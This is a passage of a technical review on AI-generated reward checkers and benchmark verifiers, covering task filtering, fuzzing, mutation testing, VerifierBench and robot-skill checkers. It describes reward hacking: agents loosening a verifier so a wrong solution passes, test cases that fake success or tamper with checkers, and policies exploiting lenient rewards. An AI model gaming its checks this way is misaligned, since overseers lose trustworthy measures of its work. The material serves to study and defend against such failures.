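To study the filters, Zhou and colleagues generated retail tasks with different sets of requirements. One of the researchers then labelled 50 attempts by hand for each set of requirements.

| Requirement for keeping a task | Share of tasks kept | Errors in the labelled attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The function runs | 47.7% | Many false rejections, mostly on impossible tasks |
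| The function runs and the solution passes | 9.5% | Fewer false rejections, more false acceptances |
| The function runs, the solution passes and all three failure cases fail | 5.2% | No false acceptances, but many false rejections |

(They count a failed attempt at an impossible or ambiguous task as a false rejection, even if the function is right that the agent did not meet the objective.)

Testing draft checkers only on the known solution made false acceptances more common among those that passed. Suppose that out of 100 drafts, 10 are correct, 5 accept everything, and 85 reject even the known solution. The test removes the 85, which raises the share that accept everything from 5% to a third (5 of 15). Removing those 5 requires testing the drafts on failure cases too.

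One function that passed the solution test checked a task in which a customer wanted to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one. The function tested only whether the order's status had changed to "item modified", so exchanging the bottle for any item would have passed. A failure case with the wrong replacement would have exposed the error.

Finding no false acceptances in 50 attempts is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The attempts also came from a small model that had not trained on these checkers, and a model that is training on them may find gaps in them that the small model did not.

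Strict filtering takes a lot of computation. At a pass rate of 5.2%, it takes about 15,000 drafts to get 800 tasks. In the retail environment, generating tasks took 32 hours on eight A100 GPUs, while fine-tuning took 3. Making more attempts at fewer tasks is a poor substitute for generating more tasks. In the calculation environment, extra attempts at 200 tasks slightly lowered the benchmark score, while extra attempts at 800 steadily raised it.

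The filters can also narrow the range of task difficulty, measured by the length of the example solution. This happened when the 8-billion-parameter model was the challenger, but the range hardly changed with the 70-billion-parameter model.

Most of the remaining errors came from incomplete instructions. One instruction is to return a smart thermostat, but it includes no information about the customer's account, so the agent can't find the order. The example solution passes anyway because it contains the order number. The researchers may have created some of these gaps when they deleted order numbers from finished retail instructions so that agents would have to look them up.

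*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes *task validity*, which a benchmark lacks if a task is impossible or has a shortcut, from *outcome validity*, which it lacks if the grading is wrong. Running a solution and some failure cases through a checker tests mainly outcome validity. Testing whether the instruction is sufficient requires an agent that sees only the instruction.

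### DeepSeek's version

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a similar pairing to train a released model. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), an agent collects a database for a kind of task, such as planning a trip, and writes tools for searching it. The agent then proposes a simple task and writes two Python functions, one to solve it and one to verify the answer. The solution function can use only the tools and ordinary logic, without direct access to the database, so a passing solution shows that an agent with the same tools could succeed. The agent then makes the task harder step by step and updates both functions.

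One of the resulting tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The second day's limits on meals and tickets depend on the hotel's price. Finding a plan that meets these conditions takes a long search, but a program can check a finished plan quickly.

If the solution fails verification, the agent can change either the solution function or the verification function until the solution passes. The agent could therefore loosen a correct verification function so that it accepts a wrong solution. DeepSeek's description does not include failure cases, which would help detect this.

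DeepSeek did, in effect, test the instructions by having its model attempt the tasks and keeping only those it solved at least once in 100 attempts. This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. The filter removes impossible tasks and functions that reject everything, but keeps functions that are too lenient. It also removes some good but hard tasks. If the model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, it has a 37% chance of failing all 100 attempts (0.99^100).

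On a sample of 50 tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded 12% of the time and the best closed model 62%. DeepSeek concludes that the tasks are challenging. False rejections by the checker would also lower these scores, so the scores alone don't show how hard the tasks are.

For tasks based on real software bugs, DeepSeek ran the tests before and after applying the developers' fix. It kept a task only if at least one failing test began to pass and no passing test began to fail. This shows that the starting code fails the tests and that a known solution passes them.

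### Tests from recorded behaviour

A checker can be tested on recordings of a competent agent instead of a written solution. In *Code as Reward*, Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-4 one image of an environment at the start and one of the finished task. GPT-4 worked out the goal, divided it into subtasks, and wrote image-processing scripts to detect when each was complete. The researchers ran each script on two expert attempts and 100 random ones. A script passed if it accepted both expert attempts and fewer than 10 of the random ones. Otherwise, GPT-4 had to try again.

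In a grid world where an agent has to fetch a key and open a door, GPT-4's first script for detecting that the agent had the key tested whether the agent had come close to it. This happened in 43% of the random attempts, so the system rejected the script. The next version tested whether the key had disappeared from the image. Across the five environments, GPT-4 failed two to six times before producing an acceptable script for the final goal.

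Random attempts are easy to collect, but they contain few near misses. A robot that moves at random will almost never put a mug in a drawer, so a checker that doesn't test whether the drawer is closed would probably pass. Venuto and colleagues point out a similar weakness in a task where a robot puts several red blocks into bowls. A script that detects only one of the blocks would accept every expert attempt and few random ones. They suggest also requiring that the script not accept an expert attempt until near its end, since a script that detects only one block will usually accept too soon.

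The 10% threshold makes sense for subtasks that a random agent sometimes actually completes, such as nudging a block. It is too lenient for a final objective, because most rewards would go to failures while success is still rare.

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, turned the comparison of expert and other behaviour into a search for reward code. Their reward r(s) can be any number, not just 0 or 1. The search rates each function by its *fitness*:

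fitness = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over other states

D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. D(s) approaches 1 as the reward rises, so a function has high fitness if it gives high rewards to expert states and low rewards to the others. The search works as follows:

1. A language model reads some of the recordings and writes a first set of functions.
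2. The search picks functions to revise, favouring those with high fitness.
3. The model receives each chosen function's code, a sample of the states it scored badly, and the rewards it gave them, and writes a new version.
4. The search keeps the fittest functions and repeats.

A function can sort every recorded example correctly and still be a poor reward for training. In BabyAI, a grid world with instructions in words, eight expert attempts per task were enough to find a function that perfectly separated expert states from the rest, even in recordings not used in the search. Policies trained on these functions often did as well as policies trained on the environment's true reward. But on one new level, where the agent has to open a matching door, they succeeded only 35% of the time, compared with 79% for policies trained on the true reward.

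The choice of negative examples also matters. For tasks in a phone's Clock app, such as setting a timer, Sapora and colleagues took negative examples from other apps, including the calculator and the calendar. A function that only tested whether the Clock app was open could correctly reject many of these examples. Recordings of someone setting the wrong time would be a harder test.

GRACE can also train a policy on the best function so far, add that policy's attempts to the negative examples, and resume the search. This supplies mistakes that a random agent would not make. The researchers did this ten times for simulated walking robots. But once the policy begins to succeed, its successes also count as negative examples, which could push the search towards functions that reject correct behaviour. Labelling the new attempts individually would avoid this.

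### AutoPyVerifier and labelled outputs

If someone has already labelled a set of outputs as right or wrong, a program can search for a checker that reproduces the labels. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka built AutoPyVerifier to do this. Each candidate checker is a set of small Python functions with a rule for combining their results, which usually requires all of them to pass.

The candidates form a graph in which each arrow leads from one set to a revised version of it. A language model writes the first few sets. At each of 20 steps, the search revises the set with the highest score:

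score = F1 + α × √(log(1 + T) / (1 + t)) − β × (number of functions) + γ × feasibility

- F1 measures how well the set's verdicts match the labels.
- T is the total number of visits so far and t is the number of times the search has already chosen this set, so the second term favours sets that it has neglected.
- Feasibility is 1 if the set accepts more than half of the right outputs and rejects more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise.
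- The constants α, β and γ determine the weight of each term.

Two calls to the language model then produce the revisions. The first, the *critic*, receives the code, its error rates, and up to ten examples each of false acceptances and false rejections. It writes a diagnosis that lists loopholes, excessive restrictions, weak or redundant functions, and suggested edits. The second, the *modifier*, receives the diagnosis and the same examples, and writes up to three new sets. The search returns the set with the highest F1, breaking ties in favor of the smaller set.

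Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used GPT-4.1's answers to four benchmarks as labelled outputs: AIME (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming), ComplexFuncBench (long sequences of function calls) and IFBench (following precise instructions). They then applied the finished checkers to answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the first draft and the final set.

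| Model that wrote the checker | Benchmark | GPT-4.1's answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | AIME | 38.8 → 80.1 | 50.1 → 74.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | LiveCodeBench | 47.4 → 79.6 | 43.9 → 78.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | ComplexFuncBench | 30.1 → 85.1 | 49.7 → 49.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | IFBench | 28.5 → 42.6 | 25.1 → 37.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | AIME | 46.7 → 62.5 | 66.1 → 77.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | LiveCodeBench | 38.6 → 64.0 | 41.2 → 58.8 |
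| Gemini 3.1 Pro | ComplexFuncBench | 55.6 → 96.4 | 23.7 → 74.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | IFBench | 29.4 → 81.5 | 25.1 → 79.5 |

Some of the first-draft checkers were probably worthless. The published scores fit a version of F1 that averages one score for right answers and one for wrong answers. GPT-4.1 solved 22 of the 60 AIME problems and got 38 wrong. A checker that rejected all 60 answers would score 0% on the right ones and 2 × 38 / (2 × 38 + 22), or 77.6%, on the wrong ones. The average is 38.8%, the same as the score of GPT-5.4's first draft.

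The same arithmetic helps to explain the failure on ComplexFuncBench. GPT-5.4's checker scored 85.1 on the answers it was fitted to but 49.7 on those from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A checker that rejected every answer would also score 49.7 if Flash-Lite had solved only about 3 of the 240 tasks, so GPT-5.4's checker probably recognised none of Flash-Lite's few successes. A better checker was possible, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's reached 74.3 on the same answers. The search also made GPT-5.4 mini's checker worse on these answers, lowering its score from 49.7 to 46.1.

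### Why the development scores are too high

The scores on GPT-4.1's answers are probably too favourable, because the search used the same labelled answers to find the errors, choose the best set and report its score. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tried three values for each of the three constants, or 27 combinations, and reported the best run. With 20 steps and up to three new sets per step, they could have scored about 1,600 sets on the same 60 AIME answers. A checker that is right 70% of the time has a standard error of about 6 percentage points on 60 answers, so the best of many sets can score several points too high by chance.

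The second model's answers are a fairer test, but they are for the same problems, so neither column shows how a checker would do on new ones. A developer using this method should divide the labelled outputs by task into three parts: one for the search, one for choosing the constants and the final set, and one to score only once, at the end. The outputs should also come from several models, including the one that will be trained.

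Some functions the search found would be poor rewards even if their scores were accurate. The best set for AIME rejects any answer containing the word "try" 12 times or more. This may help predict which of GPT-4.1's answers are wrong, because a struggling model often tries one approach after another. A policy trained on this function could learn to avoid the word without solving more problems.

The same set also requires the final answer to match a "reference answer". A language model extracts such fields from the problem and the output before the Python functions run. If the problem doesn't include the reference answer, the extracting model has to work it out, and the checker is then only as accurate as that model. Using the checker as a reward would also require a model call for every attempt.

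### Fuzzing a checker

Fuzzing is a standard way to find software bugs by running a program on many automatically generated inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to checkers for mathematics answers, tool calls and code. The fuzzer starts with tasks that have known correct answers and alters the outputs in specific ways, such as adding a contradictory final answer, changing an argument in a tool call, or writing a program that prints the expected text instead of returning it. A loose checker and a strict one then judge each output, and the developer inspects those that only the loose one accepts.

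Ray deliberately put common bugs into the loose checkers. They accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none. These rates don't show how common such bugs are in practice, because Ray chose both the bugs and the outputs that trigger them. The more useful result is how much each repair helped:

| Checker | False acceptances after each successive repair |
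|---|---|
| Mathematics, 120 wrong answers | Accepts the first number it finds: 100. Requires a marked final answer: 28. Rejects contradictory answers: 28. Compares numbers more exactly: 0 |
| Tool calls, 500 wrong calls | Tests only for required fields: 437. Tests the tool's name: 374. Tests the arguments: 187. Rejects extra fields: 124. Rejects duplicate fields: 62. Allows no surrounding text: 0 |
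| Code, 100 wrong programs | Accepts printed text: 55. Requires a returned value: 26. Adds hidden tests: 0 |

The repair for contradictory answers did not change the error count, probably because requiring a marked answer had already removed those cases. Counting errors after each step shows which repairs are worth keeping.

Ray also tested existing open-source tools. On a small set of 40 correct and 60 wrong outputs, a tool called math-verify accepted all the correct outputs and 10 of the wrong ones. Those 10 contained the right number but didn't present it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the task requires. A stricter checker built on the mathematics library SymPy also accepted all 40 correct outputs but rejected all 60 wrong ones.

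A third tool, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but it had failed to parse any of them, so the test did not measure whether it could detect a wrong call. Ray therefore recommends reporting the false acceptance rate together with the share of outputs that the checker accepts and the share that it can parse.

Gaps like these are easy to find by trial and error. In 94 of 100 trials, a simple search through a fixed set of outputs needed at most two tries to find a wrong output that the loose mathematics checker accepted. It never needed more than four. Ray did not train a language model on the checkers, but Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models against seven kinds of flawed checker in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They could predict how a run would go wrong from an audit of the checker alone and a short pilot that measured how often its reward reached the maximum.

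Ray advises fuzzing a checker before training, repairing the gaps, and then fuzzing it again with kinds of alteration that were not used in the repairs. He also warns against making a checker stricter than the task, since it may then reject valid answers in other formats. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) recommends a new audit whenever the checker, the task's software image, the harness or the scoring rule changes.

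A newly generated checker usually has no strict counterpart to compare it with. One substitute is to have a different model write a second checker from the same objective and compare the two. For the mug task, a script could place the mug at random positions in and around the drawer, vary how far the drawer is open, let the simulator settle, and run both checkers on each result. A person would then review only the disagreements and a small sample of the states that both checkers accept, in case the two models made the same mistake.

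## How accurate generated checkers are

Published figures for the accuracy of generated checkers vary widely. People agreed with OMNI-EPIC's success functions 72.7% of the time, and Veritas's checkers had a kappa between 0.465 and 0.787, depending on the benchmark. Results differed even more between two studies from September and October 2026 that both tested GPT-5.6-Sol. In *SEES*, the model's checkers for robot kitchen tasks agreed with the official ones on 95.9% of attempts. In VerifierBench, its checkers accepted only 23% of valid solutions to tasks such as changing a customer's order.

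### Robot checkers built from documented queries

SEES starts with long kitchen tasks, such as putting leftovers in a bowl and the bowl in the fridge. A planning model splits each task into short skills, and the system finds the skill where the robot most often gets stuck. It then trains the robot on that skill in simulation, using the checker that GPT-5.6-Sol wrote for that skill.

The first of the checker's two jobs is to filter the starting states, which SEES saves just before the robot begins the skill during a longer task. SEES discards any state that the checker already accepts. A faulty checker that accepts every starting state, like the one that accepted an empty closed drawer, would leave the robot with nothing to train on, so the fault would be obvious before training.

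The checker also supplies the reward, which the robot receives once the checker has returned true for three steps in a row. A single true result could come from an object that is only passing through the right position. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that supplies the kitchens, reports that the simulator runs at 20 steps per second, so three steps last 0.15 seconds. That filters out brief contacts, but a stack of bowls that takes half a second to topple could still pass.

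To measure accuracy, the SEES researchers collected 900 attempts by GR00T N1.5, a general-purpose robot model. There were 50 attempts at each of 18 single-skill tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning off a stove burner. The researchers ran the generated checker and the official one on every frame:

| What they compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All frames | 97.8% |
| Frames that the official checker accepts | 96.4% |
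| Average of the rates for accepted and rejected frames | 98.2% |
| Final verdicts on whole attempts | 95.9% |

SEES does not give the rate for rejected frames, but it can be calculated from the others as 2 × 98.2 − 96.4 = 100.0%. Allowing for rounding, it is at least 99.8%, so the generated checkers almost never accepted a frame that the official ones rejected.

The errors were concentrated in a few tasks. On 13 of the 18 tasks, the two checkers agreed about all 50 attempts. The overall agreement rate of 95.9% means they disagreed about 37 of 900 attempts, so the other five tasks averaged about seven disagreements each, or 85% agreement. A developer using one of those five checkers would have a reward much less accurate than the 95.9% average.

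Most of the 37 disagreements were probably false rejections, given the rates for single frames. This isn't certain, because an attempt can last hundreds of steps and three wrong frames in a row are enough to accept a failure. If the robot succeeded in about 47% of these attempts, as it did in the main SEES experiment, the agreement on whole attempts corresponds to a kappa of about 0.92.

### What the robot learned from them

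SEES repeated the cycle of finding weak skills and training on them three times, with two robot models. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Stage | Single skills | Long tasks used to find weak skills | New long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | Original policy | 47.2 | 10.2 | 3.5 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Tasks split into skills, no training yet | 47.2 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| GR00T N1.5 | After three rounds of training | 55.7 | 13.1 | 6.1 |
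| RLDX-1 | Original policy | 66.4 | 20.4 | 6.0 |
| RLDX-1 | Tasks split into skills, no training yet | 66.4 | 17.6 | 4.2 |
| RLDX-1 | After three rounds of training | 70.3 | 21.8 | 7.1 |

The benchmark's own checkers scored the long tasks, so errors in the generated checkers could not have inflated the measured gains on those tasks. The generated checkers were evidently good enough to train on. We don't know how much their errors weakened the trained policy, because the researchers did not train a comparison policy with the benchmark's checkers as the reward.

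The agreement test also covered different tasks from the training. Many of the skills that SEES trains, such as placing a drumstick in a bowl, have no direct counterpart among the benchmark's single-skill tasks. The 95.9% is therefore evidence of how well GPT-5.6-Sol writes this kind of checker, not a measurement of the particular checkers that supplied the rewards. (On LIBERO, average success rose from 53.1% to 65.4%, but the researchers designed that experiment to test how SEES chooses skills and shares training between them.)

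In a separate audit, the researchers tested ways to tell when a skill is complete during a long task. They compared a small predictor attached to the robot model with Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, a general vision-language model that saw images from three cameras. The simulator's verdicts served as the reference for 243 skill attempts:

| | Trained predictor | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| False success rate | 3.3% | 17.7% |
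| Average error in the time of completion | 10.8 steps (0.5 seconds) | 112.6 steps (5.6 seconds) |
| Long attempts in which it identified the first failed skill, if any | 92% | 45% |

The vision-language model was at a disadvantage because only the predictor had trained on demonstrations by this robot. The audit also covered just two long tasks and did not include generated checkers, so it doesn't show how much better code would have done on the same attempts.

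### The hidden cases in VerifierBench

Yin and colleagues built VerifierBench from tasks in six existing benchmarks for software agents. In 95 of its 222 tasks, the checker examines function calls. In 80, it examines an agent's interaction with an environment or the resulting state, and in 47 it examines a software patch. The model that writes the checker gets the instruction and environment that a solver would get, and has up to 90 minutes. The researchers then run the finished checker on cases that the model has never seen:

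| Kind of case | Right verdict | Cases | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 1 | 222 | The solution supplied with the task |
| Cosmetic variant | 1 | 840 | The same solution in a different format or wording |
| Alternative solution | 1 | 504 | A different implementation or sequence of actions that also meets the requirements |
| Unfinished work | 0 | 222 | The starting state, or no real attempt |
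| Partial solution | 0 | 999 | A required action, argument or change is missing |
| Near miss | 0 | 907 | One important value or behaviour is wrong |
| Regression | 0 | 501 | The attempt causes a new fault or side effect |
| Attack | 0 | 798 | The attempt exploits a gap, fakes a sign of success or interferes with the checker |

The test has 4,993 cases in total, or about seven valid and fifteen invalid ones per task. The variants make the test hard, because a checker that compared every attempt with one expected solution could accept all 222 reference solutions and still reject most of the other 1,344 valid cases.

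### Auditing the reference checkers

A wrong label or a faulty reference checker would make the scores meaningless, so Yin and colleagues audited both. They labelled each case when they constructed it, ran the source benchmark's checker on it, and reviewed the task's requirements whenever the label and the checker's verdict disagreed. They reran the checkers to see whether the verdicts changed, and recorded the exact case and checker version behind each verdict. They also looked for cases with identical information but opposite labels. For every task, they confirmed that the hidden cases would expose a checker that always accepts, one that always rejects, and one that accepts only the reference solution.

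The last part of the audit was *mutation testing*, a method from software engineering that deliberately damages a program to see whether its tests detect the damage. For the mug task, a researcher could delete the condition that the drawer is closed. If the verdicts on all the test cases stayed the same, then none of the cases covered a mug in an open drawer. Yin and colleagues made 1,410 such changes to the reference checkers, and the hidden cases detected every one. Mutation testing can't reveal a condition that was missing from the reference checker to begin with.

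The audit removed 45 of the original 267 tasks:

- All 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench had defects. In 35 of them, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In one, a browser that failed to start counted as proof that a web page had shown no alert. The last gave different verdicts on the same case.
- Five function-calling tasks had answer keys that contradicted their own rules about default arguments.
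- Three tasks from SWE-bench Verified misread test output and gave full credit to a report that contained no tests, so an agent that changed nothing could pass.

People built these benchmarks to measure agents, and researchers were already publishing scores on them, but a sixth of the tasks in the initial collection had a confirmed defect.

### Calculating the score

Yin and colleagues call their main measure, the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 100, *normalized balanced accuracy*. Because they average over tasks, a task with many cases counts no more than one with few. The following example uses four invented tasks:

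| Checker | Valid cases accepted | Invalid cases rejected | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a few mistakes | 6 of 8 (75%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 65 |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 4 (0%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 0 |
| Slightly lenient | 9 of 9 (100%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 75 |
| Crashes every time | 0 of 5 (0%) | 0 of 12 (0%) | −100 |
| Average | 43.75% | 66.25% | 10 |

The score is 43.75 + 66.25 − 100 = 10. The checker that crashes lowers it much more than the one that rejects everything, although neither would ever reward an agent. Models that often fail to produce working code can therefore score below zero.

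### Results for 19 models

Yin and colleagues first ran all 19 models in the same harness, Pi. Scores ranged from 10.6 to 62.1. The table shows some of the models, with separate scores for the three types of task.

| Model | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | Score | Function calls | Interaction or state | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 | 83.0 | 29.1 | 75.8 |
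| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 | 68.0 | 34.6 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 | 72.8 | 16.5 | 76.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 | 85.2 | 16.1 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 57.6% | 82.6% | 40.2 | 57.5 | 30.7 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 82.5% | 14.2 | 54.8 | −10.6 | −25.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 | 26.9 | 0.8 | −5.6 |

Overall, all 19 models rejected invalid solutions more reliably than they accepted valid ones. The gap was widest on tasks that involve an interaction or its resulting state, where the models on average accepted 27.7% of valid solutions and rejected 85.2% of invalid ones. On function calls, where the checker gets the calls already split into names and arguments, the averages were 79.2% and 85.8%. Eight models accepted valid function calls more reliably than they rejected invalid ones.

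Language models used as judges often accept wrong answers at a higher rate than they reject correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, cites a model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Some judges show the opposite pattern, including a trained reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

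Checkers that reject every case for their task account for most of the false rejections in VerifierBench. In detailed records for nine models, these checkers produced 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections. GPT-6 Astra shows the same pattern in a separate run. Of its 222 checkers, 123 accepted every valid case, 23 accepted some, and 76 accepted none.

On the interaction and state tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol's checkers accepted none of the attempts to cheat, but they also accepted only 23% of valid solutions. A developer who tested them only on attempts to cheat would think they were secure and miss that they fail most valid solutions.

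### A permitted query missing from a list

A capable model can write a checker that rejects everything, as happened with banking task 044 in τ²-bench. In this task, an agent has to submit a credit card application for a customer and record a reason for closing a card. GPT-6 Astra, running in Claude Code, wrote a checker that rejected any attempt using a tool outside a list of allowed tools. This rule was meant to reject agents that also made unrelated changes to the customer's account.

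The list left out a read-only query that looks up the customer's past disputes, even though the query was on the public list of tools that the model could see. All nine valid cases included this query. The checker treated it as an unsupported change and rejected all nine before checking what they did to the database.

Yin and colleagues call this an *unjustified check*, a condition that rejects solutions allowed by the instruction, the tool definitions and the environment's rules, none of which require it. Comparing the database before and after the attempt would have caught unrelated changes without restricting what the agent could read.

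The researchers traced 119 false rejections by 16 of GPT-6 Astra's checkers to unjustified checks:

| Unjustified check | Checkers | False rejections | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects some permitted ways of writing a value | 5 | 35 | Accepts only numeric device identifiers |
| Protects too many source files | 3 | 12 | Rejects a bug fix because it edits a file named `__init__.py` |
| Rejects actions that the customer may take | 3 | 27 | Requires the agent to make a call that the customer may also make |
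| Leaves out members of a category | 3 | 27 | Does not count headphones as an office item |
| Omits read-only tools | 2 | 18 | Rejects the query about past disputes |

These checkers were chosen to explain particular failures, so the table doesn't show how common each kind is. In the headphones example, one missing keyword made the checker reject all nine valid cases. The checker had to find an order with three office items, and the order contained a keyboard, headphones and an office chair. Its keyword list included "headset" but not "headphones", so it counted only two items.

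### Why self-tests missed these mistakes

The model had tested its banking checker on a correct solution of its own. The checker rejected the solution because the model had used up its 20 permitted runs of the environment, so the checker could not replay it. The model wrote that it had not finished testing, but submitted the checker. Even with another run available, the test could have passed without revealing the gap in the list, because the solution did not use the missing query.

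For eight of the 16 checkers, no correct solution had passed a complete self-test when the model finished. For the other eight, the self-tests passed but used only solutions that the unjustified check allowed. Yin and colleagues call this *confirmatory self-testing*.

The bug fix in the table comes from Django, a web framework. The checker was supposed to stop agents from tampering with the tests, but it rejected changes to any file called `__init__.py`, including ordinary source files. The valid fixes all edited such a file. The model put the fix in `query.py` instead when it tested the checker. The model then repaired several technical problems until the correct patch passed and the wrong ones failed, but it left the unjustified rule in place.

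More self-tests of the same kind would not have helped, nor would more wrong solutions. A wrong patch may break both a real requirement and the unjustified rule, so the checker can correctly reject it by applying the unjustified rule.

Yin and colleagues suggest tracing every condition in a checker back to the task's rules, then changing a solution in one way that the rules allow and confirming that the checker still accepts it. For the banking task, the change would be an added harmless query. They also suggest reserving some runs of the environment for the final version. They have not tested this advice. Labelled solutions from another source, like those Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used to improve their checkers, avoid some of the problem because they need not depend on the checker writer's assumptions.

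### Harness and reasoning effort

The same model can score much higher or lower in a different harness. Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 54.0 to 66.2, the best of all 36 combinations of model and harness. Gemini CLI raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 35.7 to 50.7 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 14.2 to 5.0. Codex lowered the scores of all five models tested in it, and cut GPT-5.6-Sol's by about half, from 52.9 to 26.2.

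Some of these differences have visible causes. In one retail task, a customer wants to exchange a pair of earbuds. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 performed the exchange in the environment and saved the resulting state for the checker to compare against, and this checker accepted all nine valid cases. In Pi, the model wrote down what it expected the exchange to look like but never managed to run it, and the resulting checker accepted none of the valid cases. Both checkers rejected all eight invalid cases.

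The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness, because settings such as reasoning effort also differed. Each combination was used to write its checkers only once, so small gaps between scores may be due to chance.

A separate experiment compared low and high reasoning effort in GPT-6 Astra. High effort changed the overall score by +0.5 in Pi and −1.3 in Claude Code. It raised scores on code tasks (+3.8 and +1.4) but lowered them on interaction and state tasks (−5.4 and −3.6).

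One possible reason is the limit of 20 runs. In Pi, the model exceeded the limit on 4 of 127 tasks at low effort and on 77 at high effort. On 30 of the 32 τ²-bench tasks, the model at high effort used up its runs before writing a first version of the checker. *CheckerBench* (2026), in which agents write programs that look for flaws in source code, also found that running out of budget was the most common type of failure, at 25% of 4,360 failed runs.

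High effort can also make a checker accept more outputs, both correct and incorrect. On function calls in Pi, it led to 63 more correct acceptances, but introduced 128 false acceptances and corrected only three others.

### Why the two studies differ

On the scale that VerifierBench uses, the robot checkers in SEES would score about 96 on single frames. The same model scored 16.1 on VerifierBench's interaction and state tasks. The studies differ in several ways that could account for this:

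| | SEES | VerifierBench, interaction and state tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the task | One skill, such as closing a fridge | Often several steps and rules |
| What the checker reads | The current state, through documented query functions | A record of actions, or code that it may have to run again |
| Valid solutions | Many movements, but usually one simple end state | Different actions, tools and formats |
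| Attempts in the test | 900 ordinary attempts by one robot policy | 1,411 cases that researchers constructed, including valid variants |
| Reference checker | Official checkers from the developers of the simulated kitchens | Checkers from three other benchmarks, after an audit |

No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so any explanation of the gap is partly inference. The query functions are probably the largest factor. For "close the fridge", the simulator already has a function that reports how far the door is open, so the model only has to call it and pick a threshold. For a banking task, the model has to work out the correct final state of the database from policies and tools. GPT-5.6-Sol's score of 85.2 on function calls fits this explanation, because the checker also receives organised evidence there. But those tasks come from different benchmarks and may be easier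 for other reasons.

The choice of attempts probably also affects measured accuracy. A robot can close a fridge by pushing the door in many ways, and a checker that reads only the door's position will accept them all. The SEES test also contains no deliberate near misses, such as those VerifierBench makes by changing a single value in a correct solution. A checker can easily reject an attempt that leaves the fridge wide open.

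Finally, the generated robot checkers and the official ones may call some of the same query functions. If both use one function to decide whether a cup is in a cabinet, they will agree on that even if the function is wrong. The model in VerifierBench has no shared function to rely on and has to work out the expected result itself.

### What agreement with a reference leaves open

Song and colleagues found 18 flaws in the official RoboCasa365 checkers, 17 of which led to false acceptances. Eight of the flaws came from loose geometric criteria. One checker, for example, counts a straw lying across the rim of a cup as inside it. In a test of agreement with the official checkers, a generated checker would lose points for correctly rejecting the straw, but not for calling the same geometric function and repeating the mistake.

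To see how much the flaws matter in practice, Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and scored the same attempts again:

| Policy | Success with original checkers | Success with repaired checkers | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5, all training data | 41.2% | 38.8% | 2.4% |
| GR00T N1.5, 30% of the data | 37.7% | 33.8% | 5.4% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 38.2% | 34.8% | 6.1% |
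| REKI-2B | 29.8% | 28.2% | 1.5% |

For two other policies, no verdicts changed. The changes are about as large as the 4.1% disagreement that SEES measured, so that disagreement can't be read as the generated checkers' true error rate. Some of the 37 disputed attempts could be mistakes by the official checkers, and some of the other 863 could be mistakes that both checkers made. (The flaws may be less common in the 18 tasks that SEES used, since Song and colleagues also audited longer ones.)

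Benchmark errors can be much larger. Li and colleagues report in their robotics survey that one method's success rate on part of the robot benchmark LIBERO-PRO rose from 0.4% to 53.2% after an audit's revisions, moving it from last place to first.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging robots and finds that a method's quality is measured in three ways: agreement with human labels, the performance of policies trained on its verdicts, and behaviour under reward hacking. SEES tested its checkers against other code instead of human labels, and also reported how the trained policies performed. VerifierBench tested only agreement, and none of its checkers has been used to train an agent.

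Agreement also depends on which policy's attempts the researchers score. In RoboTwin 2.0, another benchmark that Song and colleagues audited, the official checker for pressing a bell accepts a gripper that stops above the bell without touching it. With the repaired checker, the success rate of the X-VLA policy fell from 95% to 20%. Another policy, LingBot-VA, kept all its successes, so a test of the official checker on that policy's attempts alone would have found no false acceptances.

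## What a checker's mistakes do to learning

A checker's error rates can differ between policies, as they did on the bell-pressing task, so training can change them. If the rates stay the same, better policies still earn more reward, and the errors mostly slow learning. But if the policy can make false acceptances more common, it can earn more reward while getting worse at the task.

### The success rate that training sees

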